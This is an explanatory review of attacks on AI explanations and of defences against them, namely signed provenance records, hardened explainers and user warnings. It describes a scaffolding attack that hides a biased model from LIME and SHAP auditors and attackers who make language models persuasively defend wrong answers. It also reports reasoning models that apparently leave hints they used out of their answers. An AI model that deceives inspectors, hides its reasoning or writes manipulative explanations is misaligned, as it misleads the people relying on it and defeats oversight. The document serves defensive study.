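# Defences against manipulated AI explanations: disclosing their origin, training explainers against attack, and warning users

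## What a manipulated explanation is and who can alter it

An AI system that scores a loan application or reads a chest X-ray often gives its user a reason along with the result. The reason may be a ranked list of factors, a heatmap laid over the image, or a few sentences of text. Developers add these explanations so that a loan officer, doctor or judge can tell when to accept the result and when to overrule it. The explainer is the algorithm or model that produces the explanation. It may be the same model that produced the result or a separate program.

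A manipulated explanation is one that somebody has deliberately chosen, altered or framed to make people trust an output more than it deserves. The output itself need not change. Anyone who wants people to accept a bad result has a motive to tamper with the explanation.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes an AI-assisted decision as a chain. A model takes an input *x*, such as a patient's record, and returns an answer *ŷ* with an explanation *e*. A person reads both and makes the final decision, which may differ from *ŷ*. Most research on attacks against AI concerns the step from *x* to *ŷ*, where an attacker tries to make the model answer wrongly. Attacks on explanations instead use *e* to influence the person's decision.

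### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each feature of the input a number for its influence on the output. LIME, one of the two best-known methods, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In their illustration a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards that prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It only needs to send queries and read the answers:

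1. It describes the case as a set of simple parts, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. It makes many altered copies of the case, often thousands, by removing parts at random (with tables of numbers, it adds random noise to the values).
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original case.
5. It fits a simple linear formula to the weighted results, limited to a handful of features, and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

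So the explanation rests on how the model answers cases that LIME made up.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives SHAP from game theory. SHAP gives each feature the average change in the expected prediction when that feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. These values must sum to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. If the average applicant scores 0.30 and this one scores 0.75, the SHAP values for income, debts and all other features must total 0.45. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, also depends on artificial queries. Both methods give post-hoc explanations, meaning that they produce the explanation after the output and do not read it off the process that produced the output.

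Language models explain their answers in words. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. A product may show the user the whole trace, a summary of it, or only a post-hoc text that the model writes when somebody asks why it answered as it did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model generates such text in the same way as any other text, with no access to a record of how it arrived at the answer. A language model can also put another explainer's numbers into sentences, such as by turning a table of SHAP values into a paragraph for a patient. This adds another source of error, since the paragraph can leave out or invent a cause even when the table is sound.

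### Faithful, plausible and true

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticised researchers for conflating the two. Both properties are separate from whether the explanation's statements about the world are true.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a faithful explanation that no reader would find plausible as a reason. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The explanation looked absurd because it accurately showed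 a flaw in the classifier, which a user needs to know about.

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. A film service tells a viewer that it recommends *The Bourne Identity* because the film is a spy thriller like others the viewer enjoys. The description of the film is correct, but the algorithm based its recommendation on what people with similar viewing habits had liked, not on what the film is about. In a companion example, the service recommends the same film because, like *Casino Royale*, it takes place in Paris. That explanation contains a factual error.

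These properties are also separate from the correctness of the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can answer wrongly and still give a faithful account of its bad reasoning, which helps a reader catch the error. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

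People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need one. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this heatmap, although it misreports the model's reasoning every time. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to conflicting conclusions across tasks and models.

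One such test plants a hint in a question and checks whether the model's output acknowledges using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. The hints included a user's own suggested answer and information in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answer texts. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though part of the gap may exist because answers are shorter than traces. Either way, users who see only the answer text are less likely to learn that the hint was used.

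No one in Young's experiment was trying to deceive a reader. Many bad explanations are similarly unintended. The model may hallucinate a fact, pick up a bias from its training data, or offer a tidy story in place of the real cause. Maes and colleagues distinguish such errors from deception by a system's owners or builders, who may gain when users accept its recommendations. Readers often cannot tell the two apart from the text alone, but the difference matters for defence. Honest errors are not designed to evade a check, so a check that catches most of them works well against them. An attacker can keep trying explanations until one passes, so a success rate measured on honest errors may mean very little against manipulation.

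### Where each attacker can act

The provider of a system has the most freedom to manipulate explanations, since it chooses the model, the explainer and the settings of both. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) gave its name to the practice in which a company explains an unfair model with a second, fairer-looking model that mimics the first one's decisions closely enough to pass for a summary of them. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, that such a stand-in could also rationalise decisions about people outside the group it was built for, so new complaints may not expose the provider.

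A provider may not need a stand-in. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and has several possible explanations for each refusal. The bank could tell an applicant that she would have received the loan had she belonged to another group, but it tells her instead that she would have received it with double the income. Both statements may correctly describe the same model, in which case the manipulation lies entirely in the choice between them, and checking whether the chosen statement is true would not reveal it.

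Someone who controls a language model's prompt or fine-tuning can shape its explanations without being the provider. Fan and colleagues describe a clinical decision-support tool that takes its prompt templates and explanation style from one central configuration, so anyone who can insert instructions there changes the explanations that every doctor reads. An attacker can also target the software that carries the text to the user, such as a plug-in or a layer between the model and a web page. Fan and colleagues assume that this attacker can rewrite the explanation but cannot touch the model's computation, so the model's logs would look normal.

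The remaining attacker alters the input. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed attacks on explanations and defences against them, sorted the attacks mainly by whether they change the data, the model or both, and described ten common types in one notation. For a model *f* and an explainer *g*, the input attack replaces *x* with a slightly different *x′* so that the output *f(x′)* stays about the same as *f(x)* while the explanation *g(f, x′)* differs from *g(f, x)*. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, did this to models that match images with text, using changes to the picture too small for a person to notice.

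Babadi and Karimipour give the example of an altered chest X-ray. The model still correctly finds pneumonia, but the alteration moves the heatmap away from the diseased part of the lung, and the radiologist begins to doubt a correct diagnosis. A manipulated explanation in the sense used here would instead make a wrong diagnosis convincing by placing the heatmap somewhere plausible. The same kind of technique could presumably do this, though the X-ray case is an illustration and the experiments used everyday photographs.

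### A biased model that passes inspection

A provider can still deceive an inspector who distrusts it and runs the explainer herself. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed this with an imagined company that wants to deploy a biased model for decisions on bail, parole or credit. Regulators and customers may query the model, and they use LIME or SHAP to look for discrimination. The company controls only the model, not their software, and it builds what the paper calls a scaffolding around the model.

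Their best-known test uses the COMPAS data, records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica collected. The attack has three parts. A biased model *f* labels every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. A harmless model *ψ* ignores race and follows a made-up feature that has no correlation with it. A detector, which is an ordinary classifier trained on real records and altered copies of them, guesses whether an incoming record describes a real person or is one of an explainer's artificial queries. The company then deploys the combination *e*:

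*e(x) = f(x)* if the detector takes *x* for a real record, and *e(x) = ψ(x)* otherwise.

The system applies the biased model to real defendants and the harmless one to the made-up cases that the explainer mostly relies on. The two kinds of record are not hard to tell apart, because LIME adds random noise to every value and the results look little like real people. For instance, a record may show a fractional number of past offences.

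For one defendant in the data, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and gave every other feature zero. After the attack, it gave race zero and the made-up feature 0.42. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every held-out test record. The combined model still returned the biased model's answer for all of these records, so the company could hide the bias without changing its decisions.

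The attack worked somewhat less well against SHAP. It removed race from first place in 84% of the records, and in only 67% when the harmless model used two made-up features. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP values must add up, which tends to spread the credit over several features and leaves some of it on race. The version of the attack built for SHAP also matched the biased model less closely, agreeing with it on 91% of real records.

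How well the manipulation works depends largely on the detector. Slack and colleagues measured the detector by its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, with 1 as perfect. LIME was very vulnerable once the score passed about 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to be affected at around 0.45, but only a very accurate detector could keep race completely hidden in them. A model built to defeat LIME was ineffective against SHAP, so an inspector who ran both methods without announcing which ones they would use would have had a better chance of catching the manipulation.

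The biased model in this test is exaggerated. A real one would more likely combine race with features correlated with it, and the experiment does not measure how well a scaffolding would hide that. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, draw a far more general conclusion from this line of work: no post-hoc method can certify that a model reasons fairly, because that requires knowing what the model would do if a person's race were different, and observed data cannot show this without assumptions about causes. They may be right, but their conclusion rests on a theoretical argument. Slack and colleagues found that two popular methods failed because a simple classifier could recognise their queries, a weakness specific enough for someone to try to repair.

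### A wrong recommendation with a good reference

In the scaffolding attack, LIME's calculations were correct, but they were based on the model's responses to LIME's own queries, which the company had rigged. When a language model writes the explanation, there is no such calculation, and the attacker can alter the text directly.

A financial assistant wrongly recommends a share fund to a client who will need her money in two years. Without interference, it might explain that it chose the fund because of patterns in historical data, which would persuade few people. An attacker who controls the software between the assistant and the client's screen replaces this with a more persuasive explanation. Fan and colleagues give an example, a sentence in a neutral, professional tone that cites a 2021 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics* for the claim that portfolios selected with environmental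 and social criteria earn higher returns for their risk. If the client looks up the journal, she will find that it exists, but she won't learn whether shares suit someone who needs cash in two years.

In what Fan and colleagues call an adversarial explanation attack, the wrong answer stays the same and only the framing of its explanation changes. They had a language model write explanations for answers they had fixed in advance, some right and some wrong, and showed them to 205 people. When participants relied on the explanation, they reported nearly as much trust for wrong answers as for right ones. The experiment tested how readers respond to such text and did not involve breaking into any financial or medical system. The study assumes, reasonably, that attackers can insert the text through prompts, fine-tuning or rewriting software.

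### Where a defence can act

One defence is for the provider to disclose, and perhaps prove, the explanation's provenance, which is the record of what produced it, from which inputs and instructions, and who changed it afterwards. This record would expose the rewriting software in the financial example. It would help less against the bank, which could truthfully document that it had picked the explanation about income.

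Developers can also train the explainer against attacks, so that a slightly altered image no longer changes the heatmap and an instruction to persuade no longer distorts a written explanation. This helps a provider who wants sound explanations and faces outside attackers. It offers little protection when the provider is the attacker, because the provider can choose not to install the hardened explainer.

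The last place is the reader, and a notice can warn them that the text may be meant to persuade. Who the attacker is matters less here, because every manipulated explanation has to reach a reader to have any effect. But a warned reader still has to decide whether to trust the explanation, and cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful.

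## How far manipulated explanations keep people trusting wrong answers

The case for defending readers depends on how much a persuasive explanation increases their trust in a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues' experiment is the most direct attempt to measure this for explanations attached to an AI's answer. Its main result, that people trusted wrong and right answers almost equally, holds for only part of the data.

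### Rating explanations of right and wrong answers

Each of the 205 participants worked through 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions researchers use to test language models. For each question, the screen showed the options, the one the AI had supposedly chosen, and an explanation. The AI's answer was right on 10 questions and wrong on 30, in random order. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason: the explanation, their own confidence about the answer, their attitude to AI models, or something else.

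Llama-3.3-70B, the language model that wrote the explanations, had instructions to assume that the given answer was correct and to persuade the reader of it in two to five sentences. Fan and colleagues also told it how to frame each explanation, along four dimensions:

- Reasoning: a what-if comparison, a list of the factors behind the answer, an analogy or example, a step-by-step derivation, a statement of uncertainty, a shift in the standard for judging the answer, or a plain statement with none of these.
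- Evidence: citations and statistics, equations and proofs (only for maths and logic questions), or a vague reference to patterns the model has learned.
- Tone: flattering, empathetic or neutral.
- Format: visual emphasis such as bullet points, tables and emoji, or plain prose.

These options make 126 combinations. Smaller language models checked that each explanation followed its assigned combination, and one also estimated how much an average person would trust it. The researchers then dropped the least convincing explanations, as a competent attacker would.

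One sample question in the survey is about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI's answer is "upward movement of the epiglottis", but the epiglottis folds down over the airway. The explanation includes sympathy for the reader about how hard biology is, a comparison of the epiglottis to a lid, and a citation of a well-known physiology textbook with its ISBN. The lid comparison is fair, but a reader in a hurry could easily miss that it counts against the answer, since a lid has to come down to close anything.

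To measure the effect, Fan and colleagues define a trust miscalibration gap:

*ΔT(q, s) = E[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E[T(u, q, e_B(q))]*

Here *T(u, q, e)* is the rating user *u* gives on question *q* after reading explanation *e*, and *E* is the average over users. *e_A* defends a wrong answer with framing *s*, while *e_B* defends the right answer. A gap of zero means users trust the wrong answer as much as the right one. If they rate the wrong answer 4.5 on average and the right one 5, the gap is −0.5.

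### Nearly equal trust, in two thirds of the ratings

The headline figures cover only the ratings for which people named the explanation as their reason, about 65% of the total. In these, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When people said they relied on their own confidence about the answer, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Over all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, at roughly 4.4 against 4.8. The average gap was therefore negative, although Fan and colleagues write of a positive one. Wrong answers were trusted more than right ones only for some framings, some subjects and hard questions.

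Sorting the ratings by stated reason also makes the near-equality less surprising. Participants who recognised an answer as wrong would often have given that as their reason, which would have removed their rating from the headline comparison. The remaining ratings probably come largely from people who did not know the answer. The result is still worrying for this group, because they had little to go on but the explanation and could not tell wrong answers from right ones. But it does not show that readers in general trusted right and wrong answers equally.

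Fan and colleagues also treat the rating as willingness to rely on the answer, but the survey asked how much participants trusted the explanation. Participants didn't have to choose an answer and lost nothing by trusting a wrong one. Someone who rated an explanation 4 out of 7 might still have chosen a different answer.

Three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than any usable product would give, yet average trust fell by only 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 over the whole survey. Participants were never told which answers were wrong, and the small decline suggests that most did not work it out for themselves.

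### Hard questions and factual subjects

How much people trusted wrong answers depended heavily on the question. The table gives the average trust ratings that Fan and colleagues report or that follow from their regression. GPT-4o, another language model, graded the difficulty of the questions.

| Questions | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
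| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers over a point less than right ones. On medium questions there was almost no difference, and on hard ones they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Relatively few of the right answers were in maths or law, and correcting for this by giving all six subject areas equal weight widens the overall difference in trust from 0.37 to about 0.45 points.

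Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in medicine and business can rely on authoritative-sounding facts, whereas readers notice bad reasoning in subjects such as maths and law. This may explain why readers trusted wrong medical answers so much, but not why they trusted right ones less, since both came with the same kinds of citations and statistics. Another possibility is that exam writers choose wrong options that look right to people who half know the subject, as in the epiglottis question. If so, the reversal may not carry over to deployed systems, whose mistakes nobody designed to be tempting. The loss of discrimination between right and wrong answers on harder questions seems more likely to carry over, since it only requires that readers cannot check the answer.

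### Who was most susceptible

Fan and colleagues conclude that younger people, less educated people and people who already trust AI are the most vulnerable. Their figures support a narrower conclusion. Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 points in the groups from 25 to 64. The gap was 1.07 points for those aged 65 or over, but there were only five of them. It was 0.19 to 0.26 points for people without a bachelor's degree and 0.51 to 0.59 for people with one or more degrees.

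Participants with a bachelor's degree separated right answers from wrong ones better than those whose education ended with a high school diploma, almost entirely because they trusted the right answers more. The two groups trusted wrong answers about equally, with average ratings of 4.38 and 4.37. Similarly, people aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers more than the youngest group did (4.75 against 4.49), but trusted right answers more still.

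The evidence for the claim about prior trust in AI is weaker. Participants who said at the start that they strongly trusted AI rated wrong answers 4.61, lower than the 4.80 from those who only somewhat trusted it. They also showed the largest drop from right answers to wrong ones, 1.17 points, though judging by the number of ratings, there were only about five such people. Participants who strongly distrusted AI rated wrong answers 3.65 and right ones 3.60, so their distrust made them doubt right answers as much as wrong ones.

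Familiarity with AI did not clearly help either. People who called themselves slightly familiar with it marked wrong answers down by 0.66 points, and those who said they were very familiar by 0.35. All participants came from a US university or Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the results may not apply to doctors or lawyers working in their own field.

### Which framings worked best

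Of all the combinations of framings, the largest gap in favour of the wrong answer was 0.91 points, for explanations that used step-by-step reasoning, cited sources and statistics, kept a neutral tone and added visual emphasis. The second-largest gap, 0.86 points, was for explanations that shifted the standard for judging the answer, also with citations and a neutral tone, but in plain prose. Fan and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most persuasive when it looks like expert communication.

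The ranking of combinations is weak evidence for this. The experiment produced about 1,880 ratings of right answers, or roughly 15 for each of the 126 combinations. With so few ratings and so much disagreement between people, the gap for a single combination could easily be off by half a point. The ranking shows signs of this noise. A neutral tone appears in six of the top ten combinations and six of the bottom ten. Equations appear in half of the top ten and all of the bottom ten.

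Comparisons of one dimension at a time rest on many more ratings and are easier to believe. Citations and statistics earned more trust than the vague baseline in nearly every subject. A neutral tone earned more trust than flattery or sympathy in most subjects. The choice between visual emphasis and plain prose made little difference outside maths and logic.

None of these comparisons shows how much trust a persuasive framing adds to a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues used the same framings for right and wrong answers, so the gap they measured is the difference in trust between right and wrong answers. It would stay the same even if citations raised trust in every answer by a full point. No participant saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so people might have trusted the wrong answers just as much without one.

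### What an explanation adds to a wrong label

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, included a group that saw wrong answers without explanations. They showed 589 people 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. For 289 of them, the feedback only labelled the headline true or false. The other 300 also read an explanation by GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it labelled a true headline false or a false one true.

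The paper's regression implies these average ratings after the feedback:

| Headline | Correct label alone | Wrong label alone | Wrong label with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong label caused most of the shift in belief, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowering belief in true ones by about a point. The explanation moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction in both cases. For false headlines, Danry and colleagues give the contribution of explanations as 0.32. Their figure is slightly larger than 0.25 because it measures how much explanations widened the gap between deceptive and honest feedback, and honest explanations lowered belief in false headlines a little.

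An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports much larger totals of 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings because it includes a separate group who judged trivia statements. For false trivia, explanations added almost nothing to the effect of a wrong label. The trivia results deserve less weight because an example in that version treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and lists the correct explanation, that it is bright orange, as deceptive.

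The published paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones do. On headlines, deceptive explanations shifted ratings by 0.29 points more than honest ones. However, Danry and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, and the difference may arise because people who already believe a true headline have little room to raise their rating when an honest explanation confirms it.

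### Invalid arguments persuaded less

Some of the deceptive explanations in this experiment were logically invalid, meaning the label would not have followed even if everything in them had been correct. To support the false headline that Planned Parenthood announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", one explanation describes a bus tour with a different name, which would not make the headline true even if the tour were real.

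For false headlines, Danry and colleagues found that invalid deceptive explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones, about enough to cancel the increase from explanations. (A sentence in the earlier version reverses the direction.) For true headlines they found no significant difference. They reasonably recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but the experiment didn't test such training. It also used only 28 headlines, so other differences between the headlines may account for part of the result. An attacker can also avoid this drop in belief by arguing validly from a false premise.

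Participants' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer, made no significant difference to how deceptive feedback affected them. People who trusted AI more were more susceptible to a wrong label given without an explanation, and adding an explanation did not increase the effect of trust. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline after a deceptive explanation.

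The last result seems to conflict with the experiment by Fan and colleagues, where people who relied on their own knowledge did much better than the rest. But Danry and colleagues used a different measure. They asked people how much they thought they knew, and they asked after the feedback, when the explanation may have made some of them feel well informed.

### What models do when told to defend a wrong answer

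Earlier research had shown that language models would argue for wrong answers on request. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude to convince an audience that a wrong answer was definitely correct. For each of 500 commonsense questions, they chose a "second-best" answer, only slightly worse than the right one. Online workers rated how convincing that answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation.

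GPT-4's explanations raised raters' average trust in wrong answers from 2.96 to 3.53, while those by Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10. All three increases were statistically significant, but the groups' different starting points are a reason for caution. Before reading any explanations, raters assigned to the other models already rated their trust in the wrong answers at about 3.7, and the gap between them and the GPT-4 group was larger than any of the increases. The experiment also did not measure trust in right answers, so it cannot show whether the explanations made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

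Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to count the tactics that models used in their explanations. On commonsense questions, at least two thirds of the explanations from each model selected evidence that favoured the wrong answer. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% changed the question. In one example, the first sentence describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first, but GPT-4 argued that it does not, since it leaves out the boys' clothes.

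Appeals to authority appeared in no more than 5% of explanations on either task. Yet when Fan and colleagues told a model to include citations, these raised trust more consistently than any other kind of evidence. A filter built around the tactics that models use without being told to could therefore miss one that works better. A second language model may not be a reliable filter either. Two of the three models that Ajwani and colleagues used as substitute raters also rated the wrong answers as more convincing after the explanation.

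Later work also covers explanations that are not deliberately persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) builds on findings that ordinary explanations raise reliance on both right and wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites evidence that verifiable sources reduce reliance on wrong answers, which is in tension with Fan and colleagues' finding that citations increased trust. The difference probably depends on whether readers can check the source or only see its name.

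### What a defence has to cope with

A defence has to work on questions that readers cannot answer for themselves. In Fan and colleagues' study, participants already marked wrong answers to easy questions down by more than a point without any help, so testing a defence only on easy questions would show little about how well it works. It would be more informative to use hard questions and to check that people still accept right answers, because a notice that made every reader strongly distrust AI would lower trust in wrong answers without helping readers tell them from right ones.

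A defence must also handle manipulation that reads like ordinary expert prose. Warning users about flattery or emotional language would target tones that people trusted less anyway. It would not help them spot a calm paragraph that cites a source and argues validly from a false premise. Fan and colleagues propose fixed templates, tags for verified claims and stricter rules for riskier tasks, but tested none of these.

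If a defence removed the explanation's entire effect, users would still see the wrong answer. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, the label alone, without an explanation, accounted for roughly three quarters of the shift in belief.

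## Disclosing where an explanation came from

A doctor who reads an AI system's explanation usually sees only the finished text. She cannot tell whether someone told the model to be persuasive or whether another program rewrote the model's output. A provenance record would give this information to her or to someone acting for her.

Suppose a hospital's decision-support tool reads the file of a patient with knee pain and chronic kidney disease, and mistakenly recommends ibuprofen, which can damage weak kidneys further. The explanation cites a clinical trial in which ibuprofen relieved knee pain better than paracetamol did. A full provenance record for this case would have the following entries.

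| Entry | What it would hold here |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model that wrote the explanation, and the one that chose the drug if that was different |
| Instructions | The whole prompt, including any request about tone or evidence |
| Input and answer | The patient file as the tool read it, and the recommendation |
| Timing | Whether the model wrote the text before or after the recommendation |
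| Later edits | Any program or person that changed the text afterwards, and how |
| Source of each claim | The trial, and the passage that reports its result |

Readers can easily infer too much from the timing entry, because a reasoning trace produced before the answer may still be unfaithful. Users of commercial products may not see the trace itself. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. A provenance record could at least label the text as a summary and name the model that wrote it.

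### How signing works

An attacker who can change an explanation could change an ordinary record too. Digital signatures make such changes detectable. The provider keeps one key secret, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Signing and checking then take three steps:

1. **Hash.** The provider's software runs the explanation and its record through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same one.
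2. **Sign.** The software uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and sends the signature along with the text.
3. **Verify.** The reader's software hashes the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has altered the text or the record since signing, the check fails.

The signature should also cover the input *x* and the answer *ŷ*. The provider computes *Sign(private key, H(x, ŷ, e, r))*, where *H* is the hash function, *e* is the explanation and *r* is its record. If the provider signed only *e* and *r*, an attacker could attach a genuine explanation written for another patient to this recommendation, and the check would still pass.

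A successful check means that the text has not changed since somebody with the private key signed it. The text may still be false.

### Content credentials for text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for signed records of this kind, called Content Credentials. Each file has a manifest, a signed set of statements about how it was created and edited, and later edits add to the existing record. The standard is best known for photos and video, but version 2.3, issued in January, added plain-text documents (C2PA, 2026).

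Plain text was harder to cover because, unlike a photo file, it has no separate place for extra data. The solution uses Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. It includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of the character before them. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes how C2PA assigns one selector to each possible value of a byte and uses them to write the manifest. Readers don't see the manifest, and it stays with the text when someone copies and pastes it.

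In a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for these characters, though they concede that it probably won't disturb searching or display. For an explanation, a bigger worry may be that any program that removes unusual characters from text will also delete the manifest. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, the specification advises using the method only when no other way of embedding is feasible.

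Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* also implements two other methods from version 2.4. One puts a visible block in a comment in source code or a similar file, and the other puts the manifest, or a link to it, in the head of a web page. (Encypher is a company that wrote C2PA's text specification and sells signing services.) The web-page method seems the natural choice for a hospital tool that runs in a browser, but each page can carry only one manifest, so a tool that shows several explanations on one page would have to sign them together or send them as separate documents.

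### The ibuprofen case under three attackers

Suppose first that the attacker controls software between the model and the doctor's screen. The tool's own explanation was only that the patient reported knee pain, but the software replaced it with the paragraph about the trial. The signature no longer matches, so verification exposes the change.

Signing works only if the doctor's software treats a missing signature as a failure, because the attacker can delete a signature as easily as he can rewrite a sentence. The check also has to run somewhere he cannot reach, because if his program draws the web page, it can draw a fake green tick too. Legitimate software that translates or shortens an explanation also breaks the signature, so each such program would have to record its change and sign the new version.

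The attacker could also add a line to the tool's central prompt, telling the model to defend every recommendation with trial results and leave out reasons against it. The signature would still be valid because the provider's own system would write and sign the text. Only the instructions in the record can reveal this attack, and they must be the ones the model actually received, logged by the software that called it. A hospital pharmacist or auditor could then compare them with the approved prompt. Software could make the same comparison using hashes, so the provider wouldn't have to publish its prompt.

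Few doctors would read a long prompt for every patient, but a short extract might be enough to make them wary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that a political chatbot persuaded people about half as much when a notice quoted its instructions. Disclosing the prompt helps less against an attacker who fine-tunes the model and leaves the prompt unchanged. The record would show the tampering only if it identified the model by a hash of its weights, since a name like "version 4" can stay the same when the weights change.

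Finally, the provider itself may want doctors to accept the recommendation, perhaps because the drug's maker pays the provider. It could then write the persuasive prompt, leave it out of the record and sign the result. The record would still pass every check, because the signature only proves that the provider vouched for it.

The signature still has some value in a later dispute, because the provider cannot easily deny having issued the text. But C2PA bases trust on the identity behind the signing key and allows that identity to be a pseudonym or completely anonymous. A hospital that wants someone to hold responsible should therefore accept only keys that belong to suppliers it knows. To check whether the record is true, the hospital would need outside tests or a cryptographic proof of what the provider's system computed.

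### Tagging numbers and citations

The last entry in the record is the source of each claim in the explanation. Fan and colleagues propose that a retrieval system look up every number and citation, and that the interface tag each one as verified or unverifiable. The system could then give less prominence to explanations with unverifiable claims, or block them. The researchers did not build or test this, and they expect that such defences may reduce usability or model performance.

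The value of a "verified" tag depends on what the system checked. A weak check confirms only that the source exists. In the survey's epiglottis question, the wrong answer cited a real physiology textbook, and a tag based on this check would have made the citation look even more trustworthy. A stronger check finds the passage and compares it with the claim, which would catch an attacker who credits a real source with something it doesn't contain. Since citations already raised trust in most subjects, a tag that implies a stronger check than the system performed could do harm.

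An unverifiable claim may still be true. An explanation might correctly quote the hospital's internal infection figures, which no public database holds. If the system blocked every unverifiable claim, it would remove some of the most relevant evidence along with the invented claims.

### Finding the passage that reproduces an answer

Tags start from the claims an explanation makes, whereas Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, start from the answer and search the source document for the sentences that produce it. They work with journalists on a database of police use of force that draws on more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. When a language model reads a 35-page file and names the officer involved, the journalists need to know which sentences to check.

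Let *L* be the model, *T* the full text, *Q* the question and *A = L(T, Q)* the answer. A set of sentences *P* from *T*, kept in their original order, is a verifiable provenance if *L(P, Q)* gives an answer equivalent to *A*. It is minimal if removing any single sentence changes the answer.

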